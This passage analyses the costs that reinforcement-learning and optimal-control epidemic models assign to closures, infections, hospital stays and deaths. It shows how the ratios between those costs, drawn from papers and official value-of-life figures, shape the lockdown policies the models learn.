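The rows are not strictly comparable. The Australian figures are low partly because they average the loss over everyone, including people who had no job or school place to lose, and over weekends as well as working days. The Italian wage is $89 a day when spread over seven days, but would be $125 over five working days. Mai and colleagues also use a milder definition of closure in the benchmark, the proportion of people learning or working remotely. They do not specify whether the $1.80 represents the loss of a day's work or, as it could, only the inconvenience of working from home.

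The price put on a day of closure greatly affects how much closure a program will impose to save a life. At the benchmark's death cost, one death costs as much as 55,556 person-days of closure at $1.80 each, about 1,100 at the Italian price, or about 450 at the highest Pennsylvania price.

### Prices chosen for other reasons

Some researchers do not try to estimate the cost of closure in money. Ohi, Mridha and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring optimal control of epidemic spread using reinforcement learning*, have each simulated person add to the economy by moving around. The economic term in the reward is about 1 with no restrictions, 0.75 when people move a quarter less and 0.25 under lockdown. The reward for a day is:

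R = E × e^(−8A) − 5D

E is the economic term, A is the percentage of the population with an active infection, and D is the share that has died so far. E is multiplied by a factor that shrinks as infections rise, so the penalty for lockdown falls during an outbreak. It is 0.75 when nobody is infected, about 0.34 when 0.1% of people are, and about 0.001 at 0.82%. Ohi and colleagues regard 0.82% as the point beyond which the economy no longer matters. Voluntary behaviour would also suggest a lower penalty as infections rise, but they chose the curve to express a priority and did not measure any economic loss.

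The 15-to-1 ratio between full lockdown and limited distancing in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* was also chosen for convenience. Later Australian Treasury figures give a ratio of about 5 between strict lockdown and low-level restrictions, close to the 5 to 6 that the paper cites. In the paper's reward for COVID-19, a day of lockdown carries the same penalty as missing the target by 577 daily infections. If the lockdown penalty were six times the distancing penalty, the equivalent would be 231 infections. Distancing halves a reproduction number of 3.5 to 1.75, so the outbreak still grows, while lockdown lowers it to 0.7. Early in an outbreak, only lockdown can bring infections down, and the inflated penalty favors using it later or for less time.

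The daily cost of a measure can also depend on how long it has lasted. In *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, the cost on the nth consecutive day is 800n for a full lockdown and 200n for a partial one. The cost of mild closures grows only with the logarithm of n. The paper presents these formulas as illustrative. Ten days of full lockdown cost 44,000 points and thirty days cost 372,000, more than eight times as much. Any spell at a lower level resets the count, so three separate ten-day lockdowns cost only 132,000.

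A rising cost makes sense if savings run out and people become lonelier as a lockdown goes on. The reset is harder to defend, because it rewards the program for switching lockdowns on and off. The Victorian study also assumes for simplicity that costs rise in proportion to strictness, but its authors expect frequent cycles of lockdown and relaxation to push costs up more than proportionally. If they are right, frequent cycles should be assigned a higher cost, but the reset gives them a lower one.

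### Masks and vaccination

Masks and vaccines get less attention, although their low prices were a major reason the benchmark's plan avoided closures. The listed five cents per person per day could cover the mask itself, but leaves little for enforcement, discomfort or the difficulty of teaching young children in masks. If people would pay 50 cents a day to avoid wearing a mask, the real cost would be 55 cents, 11 times the listed one. Nguyen and Prokopenko don't price masks separately but include them in the same package as staying at home, so their program cannot choose masks without also paying for lockdown.

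The benchmark sets the cost of vaccination at $40 per person. Two one-hour trips to a clinic would add another $40 if the time is valued at the median parent's wage in the Pennsylvania study. A day off work with side effects would add $162 for each person who needed one. Nguyen and Prokopenko assume that vaccination took place before the outbreak, so they don't count it as a cost of their program.

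The fast vaccination drive in the 2021 EpiPolicy example also had a set-up cost of about $100 per resident, more than the $40 for the vaccination itself. The 2023 cost list has no such item. Unlike a price per dose, a set-up cost doesn't fall when fewer people are vaccinated, so the program can avoid it only by not starting the campaign. Even with a set-up cost, vaccination would probably remain far cheaper than closing schools. Brown and colleagues cite estimates of less than $100 per influenza case averted by vaccination, against more than $11,000 for the cheapest school closure they simulated.

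## What an infection, a hospital stay and a death are taken to cost

The program compares the cost of closures with the cost of the illness and deaths they prevent. Published estimates vary even more for illness and death than for closures. Depending on the method, the death of an 80-year-old can be assigned a cost of nothing or $14 million.

### Illness

An infection can lead to treatment, lost work, suffering, and illness that remains after the infection has gone. Treatment and lost work have market prices. For the other two, health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. To calculate QALYs, they multiply the time a person spends in a state of health by a quality weight, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY), by contrast, is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness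 or disability.

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) lists the values that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses to judge its own rules, including $726,000 per QALY and a median wage of $24.43 an hour. Suppose a worker is ill at home and misses five eight-hour days, which costs $977 in wages. If the illness lowers the worker's quality of life by 0.3 for seven days, the loss is 0.0058 QALYs, or about $4,200. If one infection in 50 also lowers someone's quality of life by 0.2 for a year, that adds an average of 0.004 QALYs, or $2,900, per infection. The total is about $8,100, excluding treatment, and nearly 90% of it is for suffering and lasting illness.

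The benchmark of Mai and colleagues sets the cost of an infection at $173 per infectious day, or $1,211 for a week. At the HHS value of a QALY, that would cover the lost wages but very little of the rest of the illness's cost. At $50,000 per QALY, the same illness would cost about $1,500, fairly close to the benchmark's figure. The cost of an infection therefore depends heavily on the value assigned to a QALY, even when nobody dies.

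The cost of lasting illness is easy to leave out, because most compartmental models move survivors into the recovered group, where they cost nothing, and a one-year simulation ends before a long illness does. Designers can include it by counting the expected future loss on the day of infection. In the example above, this would add $2,900 to the cost of every infection, although only one infected person in 50 has lasting symptoms.

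The cost of a hospital stay depends on whether the amount is charged per patient, per day or per week. Gemignani and colleagues put hospital care at $2,275.20, per patient in their table but per day in their text. Their simulator charges this amount once a week for each occupied bed. Patients in the model stay nine days on average, so an average stay costs about $2,900. That is 29% too high if the $2,275.20 is per patient, and a seventh of the correct amount if it is per day.

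Their hospital cost also stops rising once all 195,000 beds are full. People who need a bed but cannot get one add nothing to that cost, but they die at four times the weekly rate of hospital patients. The reward therefore penalises overloaded hospitals only through the extra deaths, which makes the death cost especially important.

### Counting the same loss twice

The benchmark uses the same $173 per infectious day in all three of its disease models. The SIR and SIRV models don't represent hospital stays or deaths, so in them this figure would have to cover the average cost of both as well as that of milder illness. The 15-compartment model adds separate costs for hospital stays and deaths. Depending on whether the $173 already includes those costs, either this model counts them twice or the two simpler models omit them.

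A model can also count lost work twice, as a cost of illness and as a cost of closure. If a workplace is closed, a worker who is ill at home would have missed the day anyway. Gemignani and colleagues avoid this by counting lost wages for everyone in quarantine or hospital and excluding these people from the cost of distancing. However, they class the lost work of the sick as an economic cost rather than a health cost. Their reward has an adjustable weight on economic costs relative to health costs, so lowering this weight to favour health also makes a sick worker's lost wages count for less.

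Another common error is to add lost earnings to an estimate of what people would pay to avoid dying. People who pay for safety already take into account that they would lose their income and everything it buys, so adding their future wages counts part of the loss twice.

A reward can also penalize the same event repeatedly. Every day, Ohi and colleagues subtract five times the share of the population that has died so far, so a death on day 10 lowers the reward on that day and every day after. In a 200-day run, before any discounting, it lowers the total reward about 17 times as much as a death on day 190. The program can therefore increase its total reward by delaying deaths, even if it cannot prevent them. Delay may be useful if a vaccine is on its way, but the size of the gain depends on the length of the run and not on when a vaccine will arrive.

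### Four ways to value a death

The **human-capital method** values a death by the earnings or output the person would have produced. A 30-year-old working full-time at the US median wage earns about $50,800 a year. Those earnings up to age 65, discounted at 3% a year, are worth about $1.1 million today. The death of an 80-year-old who has stopped working is valued at zero, unless the calculation includes unpaid work such as looking after grandchildren.

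The **value of a statistical life (VSL)** is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $13 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a similar example with $100 each and stresses that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

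Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from surveys or from choices people make, especially at work. If workers accept a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,410 in annual pay, their VSL is $14.1 million. That is also the US Department of Health and Human Services' central figure for 2026. Agencies usually apply one figure to everybody, so they assign the same cost to a death at 30 as to a death at 80.

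The **value per life year** spreads the VSL over the years a person has left. HHS starts from a 40-year-old, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. Discounted at 3% a year, those years count as 23.1, and dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per life year. At that value, a 30-year-old who died with 50 years left would lose about 25.7 discounted years, worth $15.7 million, and an 80-year-old with nine years left would lose 7.8, worth $4.8 million.

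The discount rate changes this comparison. At 7%, a 40-year-old's remaining life comes to only 13.7 discounted years, so HHS raises the value per year to $1.03 million. The 80-year-old's death then costs $6.7 million, because the higher rate assigns more of the VSL to the next few years.

A **willingness-to-pay threshold** is the most a health system or society will spend to gain one QALY or avert one DALY. At a threshold of $50,000 per DALY and the same 3% discount rate, the 30-year-old's death costs about $1.3 million and the 80-year-old's about $0.4 million.

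| Method | Unit value | Death at 30 | Death at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | $50,800 a year until 65 | $1.1 million | $0 |
| VSL | $14.1 million per death | $14.1 million | $14.1 million |
| Value per life year | $611,000 per year | $15.7 million | $4.8 million |
| Threshold | $50,000 per DALY | $1.3 million | $0.4 million |

The threshold and the value per life year are both amounts per year of life, but they differ by a factor of 12 here because they measure different things. The value per life year reflects what individuals would give up for their own safety. A threshold often reflects what a health service can afford, since money spent on one treatment is no longer available for another. This makes a threshold a natural choice for comparing drugs. It is harder to justify for closures, because most of the losses fall on workers, pupils and businesses rather than on the health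 budget.

Nguyen and Prokopenko build a threshold into the reward itself. Their program maximises the net health benefit, which is measured in DALYs:

net health benefit = DALYs averted − (cost of distancing / threshold)

A week of full lockdown in the simulated town costs about $130,000. With a threshold of $10,000 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), the lockdown must avert 13 DALYs to break even, compared with 1.3 at a threshold of $100,000. Programs were trained at both thresholds and at $50,000.

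### A human-capital formula with two units

Gemignani and colleagues calculate the cost of a death from lost wages:

death cost = p × 365 × ω × years lost

Here ω is the average wage of $625, the number of years lost per death is 20, and p is 0.151, the share of the dead who were under 65. The cost of a death is then 0.151 × 365 × $625 × 20, or about $689,000. If the $625 is a weekly wage, as the parameter table lists it, the formula should use 52 weeks instead of 365 days, and the cost falls to about $98,000.

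The paper also describes p inconsistently. The text calls it the proportion of the working-age population, which is about 64% in Italy, while the table calls it the fraction of under-65s among the dead. Only the table's description fits the value of 0.151. Reusing the formula with the working-age share would make a death more than four times as expensive.

Because p counts only people under 65, the other 85% of deaths add nothing to this term. The simulator has no age groups, so it charges the average of $689,000 for every death, and the program cannot protect older people less than others. In a model with age groups, the same formula would charge $4.6 million for each death under 65 and nothing for each death at 65 or over. A program could then let the infection spread among older people and be charged only for their hospital care and any lost work attributed to them.

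The number of years is also questionable. Gemignani and colleagues define the 20 years as years of life lost, but the formula counts a full year's wage for each one. Someone who dies at 60 loses perhaps five to seven working years, while someone who dies at 25 loses about 40. The formula doesn't discount future wages either. Discounting them at 3% would reduce the $98,000 to about $73,000.

The mistake over units matters much more than the hospital costs. In the model, 37% of people admitted to hospital die there, so the expected death cost of an admission is about $256,000 with the formula as written, or about $36,000 if the formula uses a weekly wage. The stay itself costs $2,900.

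### Official values

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million for 2025. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists yearly values from $9.1 million for 2012 to $11.6 million for 2020. Most of the increase since 2012 comes from inflation and the rest from higher incomes. An optimiser that combines a VSL from an old paper with current closure costs may therefore put too little value on a death.

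The HHS central estimate of $14.1 million for 2026 is almost the same, but HHS also publishes a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. HHS takes this range from a review of VSL studies and updates it for inflation and income. It assumes the VSL will keep rising by about 1.1% a year in real terms, in line with earnings.

British values are much lower. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, the government's guide to appraising policies, values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. The HHS value of $726,000 is roughly eight times as high. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England, long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, the government announced that this would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a medicines deal with the United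 States. A death that results in the loss of six QALYs is valued at £150,000 to £210,000 using NICE's new threshold and £420,000 using the Green Book value.

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits, including avoided deaths, of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to January 12, when the agency released its analysis of a new rule on gas turbines.

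That analysis, EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), argues that earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. It lists the valuation of deaths as one source of uncertainty, but most of its criticism concerns the link between emissions and health. It criticizes applying a single national benefit to every ton of pollution, regardless of where people live. The agency will still estimate emissions and may resume using money values once it is confident in its models. It did not set the VSL to zero or reject it for other purposes.

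In the cost-benefit total, though, a benefit without a money value counts the same as a benefit of zero. The EPA estimates that the turbine rule will save between $6 million and $87 million over eight years. The saving is in fuel, because the rule allows efficient turbines that also emit more nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants. The total includes the fuel but not the harm to health. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes the EPA's decision not to put a money value on that harm. Uncertainty is a better reason to publish a range, as HHS does for its VSL, than to leave the benefit out. An epidemic optimiser has the same problem, because it gives no weight to a harm that has no number in its reward.

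### Large risks

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from small risks, but a pandemic can bring large ones. At a VSL of $14.1 million, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $141 to the average person, which most people in a rich country could pay. By the same calculation, removing a 5% risk, which an infection might pose to an old and frail person, would be worth $705,000. Few people have that much money, so most would pay less than the VSL implies.

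*Two numbers, one decision*, from the British health-economics institute OHE, raises this problem for deaths from climate change. It also points out that the VSL is based on sudden deaths, while many climate deaths follow long exposure. Epidemic deaths are closer to sudden deaths, so the size of the risk is the greater difficulty here. Still, a government that sets its policy before anyone knows who will fall ill is reducing a small risk for most people, and a VSL is more reasonable for that decision than for a choice about one patient.

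### Differences in income

The VSL rises with income because richer people can pay more for safety. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* reports average values of about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in high-income and OECD countries. The $7.1 million figure is ten times the larger death cost in the Italian model and more than 70 times the smaller one.

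Many poorer countries have no estimates of their own. Wijnen, Dahdah and Pkhikidze (2025), in *The value of a statistical life in the context of road safety*, describe the usual solution, which is to take a value from another country and adapt it. The standard formula is:

VSL here = VSL there × (income here / income there)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* recommends starting from a US value of $9.6 million. For a country with a tenth of US income, the cost assigned to a death then varies by a factor of ten, from about $3 million if ε is 0.5 to $960,000 if ε is 1 and about $300,000 if ε is 1.5.

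Adjusting the VSL for income affects a learned plan less than the change in the VSL alone would, because closures also cost less where wages are low. If wages and the VSL are both a tenth of the US level, which implies an income elasticity of 1, a death is worth the same number of closure days in both countries. At the same wages, a death in the poorer country is worth about a third as many closure days as in the US if the elasticity is 1.5, and about three times as many if it is 0.5. Adjusting only the VSL or only wages can cause a serious error, for example when researchers combine a US VSL with local wages.

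### Differences in age

COVID-19 killed mostly older people, so the treatment of age makes a large difference. In *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* (2021), Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren applied three assumptions to the ages of Americans who died of it:

- If the VSL is the same at every age, the average death costs $10.63 million.
- If every year of remaining life has the same value, the average is $4.47 million.
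- If the VSL rises until middle age and then falls, the average is $8.31 million.

The first figure is 2.4 times the second, although both rest on the same evidence about what an average adult would pay. Studies of actual choices do not settle which figure to use, because much of their evidence comes from wages and few 80-year-olds have jobs.

Some of these assumptions enter a model without anyone discussing them. Vanadia and Shaw (2022), in *Utilitarianism on the front lines*, call this the "hidden assumptions" problem. Counting QALYs, for example, gives less weight to the death of a very old person than to that of a young, healthy one. A designer may choose QALYs because they are standard in health economics, without asking whether the public would agree with that weighting.

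In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began to value a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew this guidance on February 24, 2026 and went back to one value for all ages, partly because it feared that courts would strike down rules based on the guidance.

In a simulator without age groups, the designers have to choose one average cost per death. Unless they use the same VSL for everyone, that average should depend on the disease. Under the life-year method, it should be higher for an influenza strain that kills many young adults than for COVID-19. Reusing a COVID-19 cost list for such a strain would undervalue the deaths, even if the list was right for COVID-19.

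### The weights in the Indian lockdown study

Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to decide each week which of India's 640 districts to lock down. Taken literally, the weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 2.5 that Liu and colleagues report would make a death as costly as two and a half days of lockdown, but the reward in the paper uses different units. At the end of a run, the penalty for a district is:

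penalty = 250,000 × deaths / population + 100,000 × infections / population + lockdown days / 364

This equals 2.5 times the deaths per 100,000 people, plus the infections per 100,000 people, plus the share of the year spent in lockdown. The weights of 2.5, 1 and 1 apply to these rates, not to individual deaths, infections and days.

In the average district, which has 2 million residents, one death adds 0.125 to the penalty and one day of lockdown adds 0.0027. A death therefore counts as much as 45 or 46 days of lockdown for the whole district, or 91 million closure person-days. The person-days figure is the same for a district of any size, because a larger population makes each death count for less but puts more people under lockdown. Even at the benchmark's low price of $1.80 per closure person-day, a death would cost $164 million, more than 11 times the HHS figure.

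One infection counts as much as 36 million person-days of closure, or about $66 million at the same price. Since only 1.6% of infected people in the model die, deaths add 4% to the penalty for infections. The learned policy therefore responds almost entirely to the number of infections. It locks down many districts early, as one would expect when preventing a single infection justifies locking down 2 million people for a week.

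Training uses a second, weekly reward, and the program learns from the average of the two. Deaths and infections appear in both. The weekly reward divides the lockdown cost by the district's population as well, which makes it negligible, so only the penalty at the end of the run meaningfully discourages lockdowns. Lockdowns therefore count for even less in training than the three weights imply. Khadilkar and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as exact and describe the costs as fully adjustable.

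### Death costs used in epidemic optimisers

Some rewards do not include deaths. Of the six studies that Liu and colleagues compare in their section on lives and livelihoods, one penalises only the number of people in hospital and another only the number infected or exposed.

The table shows five studies that assign a cost to deaths. The last column gives the closure-to-death ratio, the death cost divided by the same study's cost for one person-day of closure. The ratio for Nguyen and Prokopenko is based on an assumed ten DALYs per death. The Italian figures are based on equal weights for health and economic costs.

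| Study | Death cost | Closure person-days per death |
|---|---|---|
| Gemignani and colleagues, weekly wage | $98,000 | 1,100 |
| Gemignani and colleagues, formula as written | $689,000 | 7,700 |
| Nguyen and Prokopenko | $100,000 to $1 million | 12,800 to 128,000 |
| Mai and colleagues | $100,000 | 55,556 |
| Khadilkar and colleagues | 2.5 for each death per 100,000 people | 91 million |
| Ohi and colleagues | 5 times the share who have died, charged daily | Depends on the days left in the run |

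A higher death cost in dollars does not always mean that the program will accept more closure to save a life. The Italian formula as written values a death at almost seven times the benchmark's figure, but it also sets the cost of a day of closure about 50 times as high. Its ratio of death cost to daily closure cost is therefore only a seventh of the benchmark's.

The benchmark's ratio is also more realistic than either price behind it. In the Pennsylvania study, school closures cost $79 to $220 per pupil per day, or roughly $119 to $330 after inflation. With a VSL of $14.1 million, a death then costs as much as 43,000 to 119,000 person-days of closure. The benchmark's 55,556 falls within this range, even though its death cost is less than a hundredth of the official one.

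## How the ratios between costs decide the best plan

Mai and colleagues' benchmark sets the costs of deaths and closures far below US estimates. The two gaps largely cancel out because the best policy depends on the ratios between the costs, not their absolute size.

### Only the ratios matter

Let C(π) be the total cost of a policy π. It is the sum of every unit cost times the discounted quantity it applies to, so multiplying all the unit costs by the same positive number k turns C(π) into kC(π). If π* is the best policy, then for every other policy π:

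C(π*) ≤ C(π)

and therefore kC(π*) ≤ kC(π)

So π* is still the best policy. The costs can be in dollars or euros, as long as they are all in the same currency.

The benchmark's seven costs contain only six independent ratios. The most important here is the closure-to-death ratio, the number of person-days of closure worth accepting to avert one death. It is about 55,600 in the benchmark and either 1,100 or 7,700 in the Italian study by Gemignani and colleagues, depending on whether the wage in the death formula is weekly or daily. Combining the Italian closure cost of $89 with a death cost of $13 million would give about 146,000.

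### When another day of closure pays

Another day of closure is worthwhile if:

infections averted × cost per infection > people kept at home × cost per closure person-day

The infections averted include later ones as well as those on the day itself. The cost per infection is the number of infectious days times the daily cost of illness, plus the fatality rate times the cost of a death.

In a city of one million people, a closure that keeps everyone at home costs $1.8 million a day at $1.80 per person. Suppose each infection lasts 10 days at $173 a day, 0.5% of infected people die, and a death costs $100,000. An infection then costs $1,730 for illness and $500 for the risk of death, or $2,230 in total, so a day of closure has to avert about 807 infections to break even. The table shows how this number changes with the two costs.

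| Cost per closure person-day | Death cost $100,000 | Death cost $13 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | 807 infections | 27 infections |
| $100 | 44,800 infections | 1,500 infections |

Raising the death cost 130-fold lowers the break-even number only 30-fold, because at $100,000 per death most of the cost of an infection comes from illness. The figure of 44,800 is very hard to reach, because even an uncontrolled epidemic in this city causes only about 17,500 new infections on its worst day if the disease has a reproduction number of 2.

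The hard part is working out how many infections a day of closure averts. Suppose the reproduction number is 2, 100 people are infectious, almost everyone else is susceptible, and closure halves transmission. The city closes for one day and then reopens permanently.

| What happens afterwards | Infections averted by the one-day closure |
|---|---|
| Counting only the day itself | 11 |
| A vaccine stops all transmission on day 30 | 370 |
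| A vaccine stops all transmission on day 50 | 2,600 |
| No vaccine and no further measures | 3 |

Preventing an infection early also prevents the later infections it would have led to, so the benefit grows until the vaccine arrives. If no vaccine comes, the closure only delays the epidemic by about a day, and nearly the same number of people eventually fall ill. At the benchmark's costs, the closure is worthwhile only if the vaccine arrives on day 50.

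The break-even rule therefore cannot settle each day separately, because the value of closing today also depends on whether the city closes again later.

### Lockdowns at different death costs

*A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown* (Alvarez, Argente and Lippi, 2020) calculated the best lockdown for five different death costs. It used dynamic programming, which works out the lowest future cost from every state on a grid, so the results don't depend on how well a program learned.

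The model starts with 1% of the population infectious. The government can put up to 70% of susceptible and infectious people under lockdown, and they produce nothing while locked down. Recovered people can go back to work because an antibody test identifies them. The fatality rate is 1% when few people are infected and rises to 3% when 40% are, because hospitals fill up. A vaccine and a cure arrive together at a random time, after a year and a half on average.

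The death cost is a multiple of annual GDP per person, and a person-day of lockdown costs one day of GDP per person. Multiplying the death cost by 365 therefore gives the closure-to-death ratio, which is the number of person-days of lockdown that cost as much as one death.

| Death cost in years of GDP per person | Closure person-days per death | Best lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,650 | Lasts about 50 days, with a lower peak than at 20 |
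| 20 | 7,300 | Starts after two weeks, peaks at 60% of the population, lasts about 4 months |
| 30 | 10,950 | Also peaks at about 60%, lasts slightly over 6 months |
| 80 | 29,200 | Stays at the maximum for about 8 months |
| 140 | 51,100 | Starts almost immediately, stays at the maximum for about 10 months |

The main case values a death at 20 years of GDP per person, or about $1.3 million. It assumes that a year of life is worth three years of consumption, that each person who dies loses ten years, and that consumption is two thirds of GDP. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* points out that the highest value, 140 years of GDP per person, is close to the one the EPA uses. Alvarez and colleagues consider 80 and 140 too high for COVID-19, because most of its victims had a below-average life expectancy.

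As the cost assigned to a death rises from 20 to 30 years of GDP per person, the lockdown gets longer but its peak hardly changes. The loss of output rises from 8% to 12% of a year's GDP, and deaths fall by a further 0.2% of the population. Each additional death averted therefore costs about 20 years of GDP per person. This figure is a useful check on the results because it has to lie between the two death costs. A plan that loses more than 30 years of GDP per person for each extra death averted would not be the best one at a death cost of 30.

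The published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (Alvarez, Argente and Lippi, 2021), recommends a slightly milder lockdown, which covers almost 50% of the population after a month and lasts just under four months.

In this model, deaths affect the total cost only through the fatality rate multiplied by the death cost, so doubling the fatality rate at every level of infection changes the best plan exactly as doubling the death cost would. Two people who value lives equally can therefore disagree about a lockdown because they estimate the fatality rate differently. The best plan also depends on how fatality rises with infections. If the fatality rate stays at 1% however full the hospitals are, the best policy in the main case is essentially no lockdown.

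*Optimal Lockdown to Manage an Epidemic* (Devendra and Kandhway, 2022) compared Burundi, India and the United States, varying the death cost around central values of $467, $30,000 and $350,000. The best lockdown was almost non-existent for Burundi and partial for the United States. For India, it switched from partial to almost full as the death cost rose.

India has the strictest lockdown because its death cost is the highest relative to income. Dividing each country's central death cost by its daily GDP per person gives about 5,200 person-days for India, 2,000 for the United States and 650 for Burundi. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which attributes the results to the strength of each economy and argues, for instance, that Burundi's is too weak to bear a lockdown.

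All three ratios are also probably too low. Devendra and Kandhway assume that each person who dies loses 20 years of life, and they divide the value of a life by 20 to get a value per year, but they count only one of those years for each death. Counting all 20 would raise Burundi's ratio to about 13,000, which could well justify a lockdown there too.

### Gradual plans and sudden switches

Whether a partial closure can be the best choice depends on how the closure cost rises with strictness. Suppose closing everything for a day costs $2 million, and both the cost and the benefit of a partial closure are proportional to its strictness. If full closure has a benefit of $1.9 million, every partial closure also loses money, so the best choice is to stay open. If the benefit is $2.1 million, each increase in strictness adds more benefit than cost, so the best choice is to close everything.

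The best closure changes more gradually if the cost is convex, meaning that each additional step in strictness costs more than the last. If the cost rises with the square of strictness, the best closure is 47.5% in the first case and 52.5% in the second. With a linear cost, the same 10% increase in benefit moved the best plan from fully open to fully closed.

Diminishing benefits also favour partial measures. In the model of Alvarez and colleagues, the cost of lockdown rises in proportion to its extent. Lockdown keeps both infectious and susceptible people at home, and these two effects multiply, so each further increase reduces transmission by less. A 35% lockdown cuts transmission by 32%, while doubling it to 70% adds only another 26 percentage points.

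Calvia, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, worked out the decision rule for this model. It depends on the daily number of new infections without lockdown, divided by the number of people whom the government could put under lockdown. The best policy is no lockdown if this rate is below a lower threshold, the maximum lockdown if it is above an upper one, and a partial lockdown in between:

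lower threshold = w / (2θΔ)

upper threshold = w / (2θ(1 − θM)Δ)

Here w is a person's output, θ is the effectiveness of lockdown, M is the largest share of people that a lockdown can cover, and Δ is the increase in total future cost when one susceptible person becomes infectious. A higher death cost raises Δ, which lowers both thresholds. With θ = 0.5 and M = 0.7, the upper threshold is only 54% above the lower one. A fast-growing epidemic can go from the lower threshold to the upper one within days, although Δ changes along the way. Calvia and colleagues could not prove that the lowest future cost changes smoothly everywhere, so they do not rule out jumps in the best policy.

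A British example shows how a convex cost produces gradual changes. *Optimal Lockdown Policy for Covid-19* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) models a government that can limit working hours over 100 weeks. Small cuts in hours lower wellbeing only a little in this model, because people gain free time as they lose income. A 54% cut lowers it about nine times as much as a 20% cut. The study adds a penalty for each death, set as a multiple of a living person's wellbeing. The next table compares the results with the best plan without this penalty.

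| Death penalty | Working hours allowed at the start | Deaths | Average consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 80% | – | – |
| 10 | 62% | 76.7% lower | 3.3% lower |
| 20 | 56% | 83.0% lower | 4.5% lower |
| 50 | 46% | 87.2% lower | 5.5% lower |

Most of the reduction in deaths occurs without any penalty, so the percentages make the higher penalties look more important than they are. With no penalty, the best plan reduces deaths from about 3,000 per million people to 68. A penalty of 10 lowers this to about 16, and raising the penalty to 50 prevents only about 7 more deaths per million.

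Deaths still lower the total when the penalty is zero, because the total adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive, and each death removes that person's wellbeing for the rest of the 100 weeks. The size of this loss depends on the currency unit, because the formula uses the logarithm of consumption. Switching from pounds to pence would add 4.6 to each living person's weekly wellbeing of about 5.9, which would make the loss from a death 78% larger but leave the loss from shorter working hours unchanged. The earlier proof, which covers multiplying the whole reward by a constant, doesn't apply to changing the units inside a logarithm.

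The best plan can change abruptly even when closure costs are convex. Suppose a city must choose between two plans, ignoring the cost of illness. Mitigation uses 20 million closure person-days and leads to 2,500 deaths, while suppression uses 120 million and leads to 500 deaths. Suppression therefore uses 100 million more person-days and saves 2,000 lives, so the plans tie when a death is assigned 50,000 times the cost of a closure person-day. Mitigation has a slightly lower total cost at a ratio of 49,000, and suppression does at 51,000, so raising the ratio by about 4% cuts deaths from 2,500 to 500.

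If everything else stays the same, raising the death cost never makes the best plan lead to more discounted deaths. But deaths may stay constant over a wide range of death costs and then drop suddenly. Researchers have also found similar sudden shifts when retraining programs with different costs.

*Mortality Containment vs. Economics Opening* (Aspri, Beretta and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a tie in a model that also includes infected people without symptoms. A single lockdown lasts from day 85 to day 460, and the only choice is how far to keep society open. The death cost is roughly the number of days of output per person that a death is worth. When it is about 7,833, having no lockdown and keeping society 84% open have the same total cost, and every option between them costs more. The best choice is no lockdown below this death cost and a substantial lockdown above it.

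The economic cost in this model is convex, so the jump must come from the epidemic. In the paper's main example, deaths fall from 1.03% of the population with no lockdown to 0.63% at 87% open and 0.26% at 77% open. At 47% open, they are still 0.11%. Most of the benefit comes from bringing the reproduction number just below 1, so a light lockdown can have a substantial economic cost and bring little of this benefit.

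Once a lockdown is worthwhile, its strictness changes little with the death cost. Raising the death cost from 8,000 to 20,000 lowers the best opening level only from 78% to 71%. However, when two plans have almost the same reward, small errors in training could determine which one is chosen, even though the plans would lead to very different numbers of deaths.

Changes in the disease can cause a similar switch. *The optimisation of public health emergency governance* varied the fatality rate from 0.01% to 1%. The strictest policy was best across this whole range in economies where control is cheap, but where control is expensive, it tended to become best once the fatality rate passed a threshold.

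### Weights outside the cost list

Several settings outside the cost list also affect how much a death counts. One is the discount factor. At the benchmark's 0.99 per week, a death 52 weeks from now has 59% of the weight of a death today. Closures in that week are discounted equally, so the ratio between costs in the same week doesn't change. But preventing a death in 52 weeks justifies only about 33,000 person-days of closure today, instead of 55,600.

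The discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to an annual discount rate of 69%, far above the 3% and 7% at which HHS calculates its values, although Mai and colleagues chose it to reflect the importance of costs towards the end of the year. Alvarez and colleagues discount future costs even more steeply, but mainly because a vaccine and cure might arrive and prevent those costs. The benchmark has no cure that arrives at random, so this reason doesn't apply.

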